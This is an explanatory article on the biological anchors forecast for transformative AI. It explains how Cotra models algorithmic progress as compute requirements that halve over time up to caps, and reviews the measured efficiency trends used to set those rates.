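# Algorithmic progress in the biological anchors forecast: modelling better software as falling compute requirements for transformative AI

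## What is the biological anchors forecast?

The biological anchors forecast is an estimate of when an AI developer could first afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI model. It comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Because nobody knows how much computation such a model would take, Cotra used quantities from biology as rough guides, or anchors, such as the number of operations a human brain performs on the way to adulthood. The report is more than 200 pages long, and most people know it through summaries. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in machine learning, published one in 2022 and judged, on anecdotal evidence, that the draft had already shaped the views of many AI safety researchers.

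Transformative AI (TAI) means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra also uses a rough economic test, a tenfold rise in the world economy's growth rate, from about 3% a year to about 30%. She pictures a model doing this either by taking over a wide range of jobs or by acting as an automated scientist that speeds up research on other powerful technologies.

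Developers build current AI systems by training neural networks. A network starts in a random state and works through a very large number of examples or attempts. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it does a little better next time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. In this report's shorthand, 1e23 is a 1 followed by 23 zeros. The largest training run of 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, used roughly 1e23 FLOP and cost about $1 million by Cotra's estimate. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so a run of 1e26 FLOP is 3 OOM larger than AlphaStar's.

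Cotra asks in which year some AI project might first be able to afford the compute required to train a single transformative model, which is a narrower question than when TAI will arrive. She compares the compute requirement, meaning the FLOP needed to train the model with a given year's algorithms, with the compute that the best-funded developer could buy that year. The forecast date is the year in which the compute that developer could buy overtakes the requirement.

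Cotra had several reasons for centring the forecast on compute. Many of the network designs behind the successes of deep learning were decades old, and they became competitive only once researchers had enough computing power to run them at scale. Compute is also easy to count, unlike ideas or data. Finally, training one huge model is a brute-force route to TAI. If researchers find a cleverer route, TAI comes sooner, which is why Epoch AI describes the answer as a "soft upper bound" on the date. However, money for compute may not be enough. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, points out that a developer also has to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the model a huge number of tries at the task that matters, and that last step could prove prohibitively hard.

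### The six anchors

Cotra uses six anchors, which are hypotheses about how much compute it would take to train TAI, each tied to a biological quantity. All six are for the compute researchers would need if they had 2020 architectures and algorithms and a few years to work on the problem.

Four of the six anchors start from the brain's computing speed. Cotra puts this at around 1e15 FLOP per second and supposes that a transformative model would need about ten times that, 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, because 2020 designs were probably less efficient than the brain. A subjective second is the time a model needs to take in as much as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words.

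The three neural network anchors combine this speed with the way ordinary networks scale. Networks of the 2020 kind keep a fairly stable ratio between parameters and computation, and from that ratio Cotra gets a model of about 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Larger models need more training data, so she writes

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

where F is the FLOP per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and K and α are constants estimated from past results (α is about 0.8, so data needs grow a little more slowly than model size). The term in brackets is the number of data points. H is the effective horizon, the stretch of subjective time that goes into each data point: roughly, how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse.

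Most of the uncertainty is in the horizon, H. Cotra splits its range into short (1 second to about 17 minutes), medium (17 minutes to about 12 days) and long (12 days to 32 years), and treats each as a separate anchor. The median horizons are about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year. The millionfold spread between the short and long medians accounts for most of the difference between the lowest of the three anchors, 1e31 FLOP, and the highest, 1e38 FLOP.

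Cotra argues that TAI might need a horizon of a year because it would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as humans do. Standard training methods are less efficient. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and it was still much less useful than a person in almost any language-based job. Cotra doubts that researchers can write a learning procedure that efficient by hand, so they would have to train the model to be a good learner. Natural selection did something similar over generations that lasted months or years, so one might naively expect each data point to take that long.

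The horizon could be shorter in many ways. Human feedback can reward a good first step without waiting for the outcome, much as adults praise a child for brushing its teeth. Long pieces of reasoning may break down into short steps that a model can learn one at a time. OpenAI's Dota program beat strong human players with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty. Some researchers Cotra talked to thought that learning to predict what comes next, a task with a very short horizon, would account for most of the training compute. Karnofsky reports that her reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis, and he thinks it errs toward too much compute.

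The genome anchor keeps the speed of the brain and the long horizons but shrinks the model to as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5e8. The idea is that evolution searched through small genomes that grow into large brains, and researchers might manage something similar. Cotra is sceptical because, if this worked, a model able to learn a new video game as fast as a person does should have cost a little over $2 million to train in 2020, and nobody had produced one.

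Under the lifetime anchor, training transformative AI takes about as much compute as a human brain uses while growing up. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP per second for 1e9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs 1e24 FLOP. Cotra raises this by 3 orders of magnitude because existing models need far more experience than people do, and because babies are born with useful predispositions produced by evolution.

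The evolution anchor is the total computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra estimates it at 1e41 FLOP by multiplying about 1e16 seconds of evolution by 1e25 FLOP per second, which assumes a population of 1e21 creatures, each with the nervous system of a tiny worm.

Cotra then corrects for the fact that TAI did not exist in 2020. If 1e24 FLOP were enough, some rich company would probably have built it already. She therefore rules out anything below AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP and reduces the probability of values between 1e23 and 1e27, with smaller reductions for higher values. The correction removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moves its median from 1e27 to 1e28. The short-horizon anchor loses about 10%, and the other four hardly change.

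| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of the six | higher than all of them | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's own judgements of how likely each anchor is to describe the smallest sufficient amount of compute, and she says they rest on intuitions that differ from person to person. She regards the long-horizon anchor as the naive default and gives an 80% probability that the compute it implies, or less, would be enough. The medium-horizon anchor gets the largest weight because she expects the shortcuts above to shorten the horizon by two or three OOM and is less sure that they could shorten it by five or six. Epoch AI's summary swaps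 the report's weights for the short and long horizons, giving them 15% and 20%, and a few of its medians are also off by about a factor of ten. The table follows the report, whose running totals (35% for the three anchors that need the least compute, 80% for the first five) add up only with 20% on the short horizon.

Cotra assumes that nobody develops TAI this century if the true requirement lies beyond the evolution anchor (the last row), so the forecast never rises above 90%.

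### What a developer could afford

The other, much simpler half of the model starts in 2025, because Cotra expected spending on the largest training runs to rise rapidly until then and more slowly afterwards.

Cotra assumes that the most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and that spending then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which grows by 3% a year. Spending reaches this limit in the early 2040s. The limit is based on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which suggest that a government will spend around 0.75% of GDP a year on a project it cares about. For TAI, Cotra allows 1% a year for five years. If the final training run accounts for a fifth of the total, it can cost 1% of one year's GDP.

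The forecast assumes that a dollar buys 4e17 FLOP in 2025 and that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, with the gains levelling off after about six orders of magnitude. The largest affordable training run in 2025 is therefore $1e9 × 4e17 FLOP per dollar = 4e26 FLOP, about 4,000 times AlphaStar's. While the trends in spending and price both hold, the largest affordable run grows tenfold in a little under four years.

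This is far below most of the values in the table. At 2025 prices, a medium-horizon run of 3e34 FLOP would cost about $75 quadrillion, several hundred times the world's annual output.

### The dates, and where better algorithms come in

For each year, Cotra compares a single estimate of the compute a developer could buy with a wide probability distribution over the compute required, built from the weighted anchors. The share of the distribution below that estimate is the probability that some developer could train a transformative model by then. This probability is 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

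Cotra rounds the median to 2050, partly to avoid false precision and partly because she thinks the model is probably too optimistic in the near term and too pessimistic later in the century. In the near term, regulation, missing data or some other obstacle could delay developers even when they have the money. Later in the century, researchers will have had time to find routes to TAI that do not depend on scaling up the methods of 2020. Karnofsky gives slightly later figures for the same report, with a probability of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. A difference of a few years is small compared with the uncertainty in the anchors, which cover more than ten OOM.

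Of these numbers, only the final dates account for algorithmic progress. The anchors assume 2020 algorithms, and the affordability figures cover only spending and hardware. Better architectures and training methods reduce the FLOP needed for a given capability, while higher spending and cheaper hardware increase the FLOP developers can afford. In Cotra's model, the FLOP requirement halves every two to three years, depending on the anchor, until it reaches a limit.

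Cotra's model reaches even odds in 2052 only because, by then, the compute requirements have fallen well below the values in the table. With her inputs, and ignoring any slowdown as hardware nears its limit, a dollar buys about 7e20 FLOP in 2052. One percent of the largest economy's GDP is then a bit over $500 billion (if that economy stood at about $21 trillion in 2020), so the largest affordable run is around 4e32 FLOP. At the table's values, that covers the median requirement of the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which together carry a quarter of the weight. It is about eight times too small for the genome anchor and nearly eighty times too small for the medium-horizon anchor, which Cotra considers most likely.

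According to the critique *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra said she had spent most of her time on the 2020 compute requirements and relatively little on hardware prices, algorithmic progress and willingness to spend.

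## How does the model turn software progress into lower compute requirements?

The six anchors give the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. For later years, Cotra lowers each anchor's requirement by a fixed percentage a year until the total reduction reaches a cap. In its simplest form the rule is

R(t) = R(2020) / 2^((t − 2020) / h)

where R(t) is the number of FLOP needed in year t and h is the halving time in years. The exponent counts the halvings since 2020. The cap is a number of OOM, M, and the requirement never falls below R(2020) / 10^M.

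The medium-horizon anchor has a median requirement of 3e34 FLOP in 2020, which halves every two years until the total reduction reaches a cap of 3 OOM. The requirement is 1.5e34 FLOP in 2022, 7.5e33 in 2024 and about 9e32 in 2030. By 2040, ten halvings have reduced it about a thousandfold to the cap, and it stays at 3e31 FLOP. The largest run a developer could afford in 2052, about 4e32 FLOP, is more than ten times this requirement.

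The formula covers only improvement in the methods themselves, and not the few years of design work that the 2020 figure already allows for.

### Six halving times and six caps

Each anchor has its own halving time and its own cap. Cotra allows more improvement for anchors that need more compute, because she expects harder technical problems to leave researchers more to improve.

| Anchor | Halving time | Yearly fall | Cap | Median in 2020 (FLOP) | Median by 2100 (FLOP) | Years to reach the cap at full rate |
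|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 18% | 2 OOM | 1e28 | 1e26 | 23 |
| Short-horizon neural network | 3 years | 21% | 2 OOM | 1e31 | 3e29 | 20 |
| Genome | 3 years | 21% | 3 OOM | 3e33 | 3e30 | 30 |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 2 years | 29% | 3 OOM | 3e34 | 3e31 | 20 |
| Long-horizon neural network | 2 years | 29% | 4 OOM | 1e38 | 1e34 | 27 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 29% | 5 OOM | 1e41 | 1e36 | 33 |

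The yearly percentages follow from the halving times, because a requirement that halves every h years falls by 1 − 2^(−1/h) each year. The same rates look higher as efficiency gains. If the requirement falls by 29% a year, each FLOP accomplishes 41% more than a year earlier. A 21% fall is a 26% gain, and an 18% fall is a 22% gain.

The last column also follows from the others. One OOM is about 3.32 halvings, so a cap of M OOM takes 3.32 × M × h years to reach. For the evolution anchor that is 3.32 × 5 × 2, or about 33 years, so it reaches its cap in 2053 if the decline starts in 2020. The other five anchors reach their caps between 2040 and 2050. By this simple rule, almost all the software progress in the model has happened by the forecast's median year of 2052.

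In the short-horizon row, the fall from 1e31 to 3e29 is only about 1.5 OOM, although the cap is 2. Rounding may explain this, since a starting median nearer 3e31 would give 3e29 after a hundredfold reduction. Short summaries of the model also give imprecise ranges. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* gives an efficiency doubling time of two to three years, which leaves out the lifetime anchor's 3.5 years. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the role of computing power in AI forecasts, gives caps of 1 to 5 OOM, but the lowest cap in the table is 2.

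The anchors move closer together over time because the requirements of the most demanding ones fall furthest. The medians of the lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 OOM apart in 2020 and 10 OOM apart in 2100. Some anchors also change places for a while. The genome anchor's requirement starts at a tenth of the medium-horizon anchor's but falls more slowly, and around 2040 both medians are at about 3e31. The medium-horizon requirement has then reached its minimum, while the genome requirement keeps falling for another ten years, to 3e30.

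### How the decline levels off

Cotra uses a smooth curve, so algorithmic progress slows as it nears the cap. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, she models hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress all as logistic curves, which grow at a constant exponential rate and later saturate. With a hard stop at the cap, the medium-horizon requirement would fall by 29% a year until 2040 and then stay the same.

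The curve that levels off shows the number of orders of magnitude (OOM) gained, not the number of FLOP. A steady fall of 29% a year would be a straight line on a log scale, but in the model the line bends until it is nearly flat.

One simple curve with this shape is the upper half of a logistic curve,

G(t) = M × tanh(r × (t − 2020) / M)

where G(t) is the gain in OOM by year t and r is the starting rate, 0.301 / h OOM per year. The function tanh rises from zero almost in a straight line and then flattens out at 1. For the medium-horizon anchor r is about 0.15, so researchers gain an OOM in a little under seven years at first. The table compares this curve with a hard stop.

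| Year | Requirement with a hard stop (FLOP) | Requirement with a smooth curve (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3e34 | 3e34 |
| 2030 | 9e32 | 1.2e33 |
| 2040 | 3e31 | 1.5e32 |
| 2050 | 3e31 | 6e31 |
| 2060 | 3e31 | 4e31 |
| 2100 | 3e31 | 3e31 |

The smooth curve and the hard stop are nearly the same for the first ten years. The gap is widest in 2040, when the smooth curve is about five times higher and its requirement takes nearly five years to halve instead of two. Other logistic curves would give somewhat different numbers, but any curve that never falls faster than the starting rate and ends at the same cap will lie on or above the hard stop. Any error in the simple formula is therefore an underestimate of the compute required. A factor of five is fairly small in this model, since the largest affordable run grows by that much in under three years around 2040.

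Neither version allows any progress beyond the cap. Cotra thinks real progress would more likely continue at a lower rate, which is one reason she gives that TAI could arrive earlier than in the model.

### Moving a whole distribution

So far R(2020) has stood for the median. In the model, each anchor is a probability distribution that covers many OOM, and algorithmic progress shifts the whole distribution down by the same number of OOM, without changing its shape or width. If an anchor gives a 30% chance that 1e32 FLOP would be enough in 2020, then after 3 OOM of progress it gives a 30% chance that 1e29 FLOP would be enough.

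The lower edge of the distribution moves too, so 2 OOM of progress lowers the lifetime anchor's lower limit from 1e23 to 1e21 FLOP. This is consistent with Cotra's argument for the 1e23 limit, which was about what that much compute could do with 2020 algorithms.

For each anchor, the model uses a single number for the size of the shift in a given year, without any uncertainty. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects to this, noting that Cotra called her figures for algorithms, prices and spending "much more tentative and unstable" than her anchor distributions. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly argues that the model is overconfident because it treats variables such as algorithmic efficiency as fixed values. Astral Codex Ten quotes him in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post that looks back at the forecast.

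The objection is correct about the method, but accounting for it would widen any one anchor's distribution only slightly. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra started from a distribution whose main component has a standard deviation of about 5 OOM. If the shift were uncertain by a full OOM, independently of everything else, the combined standard deviation would be √(5² + 1²), or about 5.1 OOM. Uncertainty about the rate matters more because the six anchors share it. If researchers make progress much faster than Cotra assumed, all six distributions are too high, and averaging over the anchors does not correct the error.

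The model could also keep the requirement fixed and treat better algorithms as an increase in the supply of compute. *Transformative AI and Compute* takes this approach, describing algorithmic progress as how much better a FLOP is in a later year than in 2020. If better algorithms cut the requirement by a factor of 100, a developer is in the same position as one with the old algorithms and 100 times as much compute. Physical compute multiplied by this gain is called effective compute.

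With a single rate of progress, saying that compute requirements fall is equivalent to saying that each FLOP accomplishes more. Cotra uses six rates and six caps, so in her model the value of a FLOP depends on which anchor is true. By the simple formula, a FLOP in 2040 is equivalent to about 50 FLOP in 2020 under the lifetime anchor, 100 under the short-horizon anchor and 1,000 under the medium-horizon anchor. Comparing her assumption with a single measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore requires choosing an anchor or averaging over several.

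### What a user can change in the spreadsheet

Cotra published a template spreadsheet so that readers could replace her numbers with their own. Its forecast runs from 2025 to 2100. Three rows for algorithmic progress list, for each anchor, a correction for the starting year, a halving time, and the maximum improvement by 2100 in orders of magnitude.

The correction is the number of OOM by which the 2025 requirement is higher or lower than the 2020 distribution, which the spreadsheet imports from another tab. It lets users account for the years from 2020 to 2025. If it is zero, the 2025 requirement equals the 2020 requirement and the decline begins five years late, so a hard stop would come between 2045 and 2058 instead of between 2040 and 2053. At Cotra's own rates, five years of progress lowers the requirement by about 0.4 OOM for the lifetime anchor, 0.5 for the short-horizon and genome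 anchors, and 0.75 for the other three. Users can also enter a positive number if they now think TAI is harder than the 2020 distribution suggests.

The report measures each cap from the 2020 level. A user who enters −0.75 for the medium-horizon anchor has therefore used 0.75 of its 3 OOM before the forecast begins, and should allow only 2.25 OOM for the rest of the century.

Halving times and maximum reductions are separate inputs. If a user sets the halving time to 1.6 years and changes nothing else, the medium-horizon anchor reaches its maximum reduction in 16 years instead of 20, and the evolution anchor in 27 instead of 33, but their final compute requirements stay the same. Setting an anchor's maximum to zero removes algorithmic progress for that anchor, whatever its halving time.

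The layout makes it easy to compare Cotra's assumptions with other people's. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares them with forecasts from a tournament, including forecasts of algorithmic efficiency. However, each anchor has only one halving time for the whole 75 years. Users would have to rebuild that part of the spreadsheet to make progress speed up when AI companies hire more researchers or slow down when funding runs out.

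### Incremental and breakthrough progress

The formula, the curve and the three rows describe what Cotra calls incremental progress, the steady gains from improving architectures and learning algorithms. She treats "breakthrough" progress separately. In the passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, a breakthrough is an advance that takes the difficulty of training a transformative model from "astronomically large" or "impossible" to "broadly feasible".

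Breakthroughs therefore matter for the 10% of probability that Cotra places beyond the evolution anchor. She suggests two ways the requirement could be far higher than she expects. Training methods might get stuck on poor solutions however much compute a developer uses, in which case steady halving of the requirement could not help. Or the methods might work only with a model many OOM larger than the brain, or with vastly more training data than she allows for, in which case steady halving would take far too long.

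In the spreadsheet, users enter the probability that the requirement is larger than all six anchors, once for 2025 and once for 2100. They can represent possible breakthroughs by making the second number smaller. If a user enters 10% for 2025 and 3% for 2100, the forecast's upper limit rises from 90% to 97% by 2100. If the extra seven percentage points are spread over the anchors in proportion to their weights, the medium-horizon anchor's weight rises from 30% to about 32%. Cotra thinks a starting value of 25% would also be defensible, but does not see how someone would defend 50% or more.

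This division leaves out large, sudden advances on a path that is already feasible. Suppose the medium-horizon anchor is right and somebody suddenly finds a way to cut its requirement a hundredfold. This would not be a breakthrough in Cotra's sense, because the requirement was already within the range of the anchors. It would hardly be incremental either, since it equals more than 13 years of progress at the model's rate. The formula can include such jumps only by averaging them into the halving time, which is reasonable if they are frequent and small but much less so if a few of them account for most of the gains.

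A discovery could even change which anchor applies. If researchers learned to use half-minute tasks for training that had previously needed tasks of several hours, the median requirement would fall from the medium-horizon value of 3e34 FLOP to the short-horizon value of 1e31 FLOP. This drop of about 3.5 OOM is more than the medium-horizon cap allows for the whole century. The model does not move weight between anchors as new ideas arrive, because the weights describe what would be enough with 2020 algorithms.

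Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk and one of the forecast's best-known critics, made a broader version of this objection. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expected a paradigm change too large for a term for algorithmic progress to capture. The same post concludes that no such change had happened by 2026. The nearest candidate is the rise, around 2024, of models that use much more compute while answering a question, but the post judges its effect probably too small to show up in a forecast that works in orders of magnitude. On that reading, a smooth curve was a fair description of the first six years, though those years are little evidence of whether the rate and the caps in the table were right.

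## What evidence set the rate in 2020?

Cotra arrived at halving times of 2 to 3.5 years by starting from faster measured rates and slowing them by judgement. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by the OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown (2020), was her main source. It estimated that the compute needed to match a well-known image classifier from 2012 had halved about every 16 months. It also contains a 21-year record of optimisation software in which solving times halved every 13 months. For an older survey of progress in algorithms, Cotra relied on the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thought it suggested a halving time of 13 to 36 months.

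### Retraining image classifiers to AlexNet's level

Computer scientists normally judge an algorithm by how much compute it needs to get a fixed result. A better sorting method, for instance, sorts the same list in fewer steps. Machine learning researchers more often report a higher score on a test and ignore the compute used. Hernandez and Brown held the score fixed and counted the compute each network needed to reach it.

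Hernandez and Brown used the score of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks with its results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their copy of AlexNet had a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, the share of test images for which the right label was among its five best guesses.

They compared 16 networks, including AlexNet. For most of them they took open-source versions, kept close to the standard settings, and counted how long training took to match AlexNet. The compute is then

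training FLOP = epochs × images per epoch × FLOP per image

where an epoch is one pass through the 1.28 million training images. Every network trains on the same images, so only the other two terms affect the comparison. AlexNet took 90 epochs at 0.77 billion FLOP per image, and 90 × 0.77 is about 69. EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, took 4 epochs at 0.39 billion, and 4 × 0.39 is about 1.6. The first product is 44 times the second.

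Six of the 16 networks held the record for least compute at some point:

| Network | Year | Epochs to match AlexNet | Billion FLOP per image | Reduction since AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

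GoogLeNet uses 2.6 times as much compute per image as AlexNet but needs less than a tenth as many epochs, whereas ShuffleNet reduces both. Hernandez and Brown attribute these gains to a handful of ideas, including sparser connections, shortcuts that let signals skip layers, automated searches for good designs, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network as it trains. They did not work out how much each idea contributed.

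The trend includes only the networks that set a new record for least compute, and newer networks did not always need less. VGG-11, released in 2014, needed about 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. It was designed for higher final accuracy, which it achieved.

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves a network's parameters. The standard recipe cut it tenfold after 30 epochs, and many networks passed AlexNet's accuracy at exactly that point. Hernandez and Brown instead lowered the rate smoothly for every network except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, and they saw no meaningful difference in final accuracy.

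### From 44-fold to 16 months

A 44-fold reduction is log2(44), or about 5.5 halvings, which over seven years (84 months) is one halving every 15 months or a little more. Hernandez and Brown report 16 months, which Cotra describes as the halving time of a curve fitted to the six record-holders. A summary table in the paper gives the period as six years, which would make the halving time 13 months, but the text uses seven throughout.

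With a 16-month halving time, the compute requirement falls by about 41% a year, compared with 29% for the fastest of Cotra's anchors. Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years. In a post about the paper, OpenAI compared the trend with those in DNA sequencing, where efficiency doubled every 10 months, and solar energy, where it doubled every six years.

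The starting point affects the result. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training epochs. Hernandez and Brown point out that if its designers had stopped there, the reduction would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The halving time changes much less, because it depends on the logarithm of the reduction. Thirty-fold is 4.9 halvings, so the halving time would be about 17 months.

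### What the count leaves out

Hernandez and Brown counted the FLOP in one successful training run. They left out the compute used to develop the network, which can be much larger. For example, their total excludes the compute for the automated search used to design EfficientNet's architecture.

They also left out everything that makes a FLOP cheaper or faster without changing how many the network needs, such as lower-precision arithmetic and better use of the chips. These gains can add up. In DawnBench, a contest for cheap and fast training, entrants cut the cost of reaching a higher ImageNet accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a 184-fold saving that combines better algorithms with cheaper hardware, lower cloud prices and fuller use of the machines. Cotra models hardware prices separately, so a plain count of FLOP suits her forecast better, although it misses some gains from software. *Algorithmic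 progress in computer vision* (2022), which estimates that effective compute doubles about every nine months, suggests that retraining old networks with modern software libraries hides some of the improvement.

The most important omission is the progress that first makes a capability possible. The measurement starts with AlexNet, so it cannot show how much compute earlier methods would have needed to match AlexNet. In Go, for example, Hernandez and Brown think that scaling up DQN, a program from 2013, to the level of AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. They suggest that new capabilities, on ImageNet and elsewhere, might represent a factor of 100 or more in algorithmic efficiency. They therefore regard their figure as an underestimate, probably a large one.

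### Other tasks and higher accuracy

Hernandez and Brown worried that the rate might depend on the accuracy they had chosen, so they repeated the comparison at the 92.9% top-5 accuracy of ResNet-50, a later network. They also made rough estimates for translation and two games.

| Task | Older and newer system | Reduction | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, AlexNet level | AlexNet, EfficientNet | 44 | 7 years | 16 months |
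| ImageNet, ResNet-50 level | ResNet, EfficientNet | 10 | 4 years | 17 months |
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq, Transformer | 61 | 3 years | 6 months |
| English–French translation | GNMT, Transformer | 9 | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | 8 | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota | OpenAI Five, its rerun | 5 | 2 months | 25 days |

The second row is included to show that the rate is about the same at higher accuracy. By the same arithmetic as before, a tenfold reduction in four years is a halving about every 14 months, not the 17 the paper prints. Either number is close enough to 16 for this purpose. However, both rows come from the same task, sorting the same photographs into the same categories.

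The translation results rest on less direct evidence. Seq2Seq, a translation network from 2014, took about 4.0e19 FLOP to train. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, took 3.3e18 FLOP, and its designers told Hernandez and Brown that it had matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through training. The reduction in training compute is 4.0e19 / (0.20 × 3.3e18), or about 61-fold. This compares only two systems, so most of the gain comes from one very successful idea, and another three years might not have brought a similar one.

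Hernandez and Brown warn against reading much into the results for games, because in each case one research group was improving its own system over a short period. OpenAI's first Dota training run was also unusually wasteful, partly because the game's makers changed its rules about every two weeks during the ten months of training. Some of the saving in the rerun came from training on a version that stayed the same.

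Cotra used only the 16-month figure from this table. If she had used the translation results, she would have started from a rate roughly three to four times as fast. But every task in the table had attracted a lot of research and shown a lot of progress, as Hernandez and Brown acknowledge. They suspected that similar tasks would show similar rates, but thought the same techniques might bring only small gains on others, such as certain kinds of reasoning.

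### Twenty-one years of optimisation software

Seven years is a short record for a model that runs to 2100. Hernandez and Brown found a longer one in mixed-integer programming, which companies use for tasks such as planning production or scheduling staff. The software looks for the best value of a total, such as profit, under constraints, when some quantities must be whole numbers.

Robert Bixby, then chief executive of the software company Gurobi, collected 1,892 such problems from industry and universities and ran successive versions of two commercial programs, CPLEX and Gurobi, on them. Hernandez and Brown plotted the results by release date. On fixed hardware, the solving time halved every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. Over those 21 years, that rate reduces solving time by a factor of several hundred thousand, while Moore's law would have given a factor of about 1,500.

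The steadiness of this trend is useful evidence that algorithms can keep improving for decades, but the rate is a less reliable guide. Bixby had a commercial interest in showing progress, and Hernandez and Brown say they know of no related field with more measured progress over the period. However, Bixby stopped each program after 30,000 seconds (a little over eight hours) and recorded that time if it had not found the best answer. This made the older programs look faster than they were, so the true improvement was larger.

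A bigger problem for Cotra's purposes is that Bixby measured the time an existing program takes to solve a problem, whereas the compute requirement in her model is the computation needed to train a neural network. His series shows that one kind of algorithm improved at a steady exponential rate, and Cotra has to assume that methods for training networks improve in a similar way.

### Grace's six domains

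The only other systematic attempt to measure algorithmic progress that Cotra knew of was *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It covers logic puzzles, games, factoring, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Grace concluded that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as better hardware in many of these areas, and that progress was fairly smooth over a few years at a time.

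Few of Grace's results are halving times. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year for four decades on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Go programs gained about one stone of handicap a year for three decades. The largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time spent on these records also rose about ten-thousandfold after 1990, so Grace could not tell how much of the gain came from better algorithms. In many areas of machine learning, accuracy gains were slowing.

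Converting numbers like these into the halving time Cotra needed takes several assumptions. In chess, Grace thought hardware was responsible for about half the progress, which leaves about 25 Elo points a year for software. One comparison she found suggests that doubling the number of processors adds 30 to 60 points. A year of software progress is then worth between 0.4 and 0.8 doublings of compute, so the compute required halves roughly every 14 to 29 months. These inputs are rough, and Grace calls the estimates of hardware's share very noisy.

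Cotra gave this difficulty as one of two reasons for not examining the survey in detail. The other was that Grace wrote it largely before the deep learning boom, and mostly about tasks outside machine learning. AI Impacts, a research project that keeps a summary of the survey online, similarly warns that machine learning had progressed much faster since 2013.

Cotra therefore asked Christiano, who had given Grace ideas and feedback for the report. He thought the six domains were consistent with a rate similar to Hernandez and Brown's but slightly slower, with halving times from 13 to 36 months. The chess estimate falls within this range. The fast end is close to Grace's result for mixed-integer programming, where speed roughly doubled every year. That result and the 13-month series rest on largely the same evidence, because Grace also used Bixby's tests of CPLEX, and Hernandez and Brown extended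 her analysis.

Some of Grace's results show slower progress than Christiano's range. Researchers hold regular contests for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding whether any assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Grace compared the best times on problems reused in consecutive contests between 2007 and 2011, and found that they fell by 19% a year on average, a halving time of about 39 months. Her overall summary of around 10% a year implies a halving time of more than six years.

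Grace's SAT data also fit Cotra's model, in which compute requirements fall fastest for the anchors that need the most compute. Solvers got 24% faster a year on problems that had taken more than 100 seconds, and 9% faster on those that had taken under a second.

Grace thought readers should often treat her estimates as optimistic. People notice and write about algorithms that have improved a lot, and some of her sources had a reason to choose impressive examples. She also argued that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vague ones, especially when researchers use the measurements as targets. For example, a speech recognition program can do well on a standard recording long before it works for most speakers in most rooms. Measured progress therefore tends to overstate the progress people care about.

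### From 16 months to two years or more

In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, Cotra makes a similar argument about transformative AI, giving two reasons why the measured rates might be too fast for her purpose.

The first reason is that researchers can aim directly at a benchmark. They can train two ImageNet classifiers and keep the design that needs less compute. Nobody can do this with a transformative model, because nobody has trained one. Its compute requirement can fall only when an improvement found on image classifiers or language models also works for the larger system. Some improvements will not carry over, so the requirement should fall more slowly than it does on the benchmark.

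The second reason is that a transformative model may need several partly separate abilities. Cotra's examples are vision, language and motor control. Suppose that half the training compute goes on vision and half on language, and that in 32 months researchers cut the compute needed for vision to a quarter while language stays the same. The total falls only to 62.5% of its original level, compared with 25% after two halvings. If the compute needed for each part halves every 16 months, the total does too, so the argument depends on some abilities lagging behind or on researchers having to divide their efforts.

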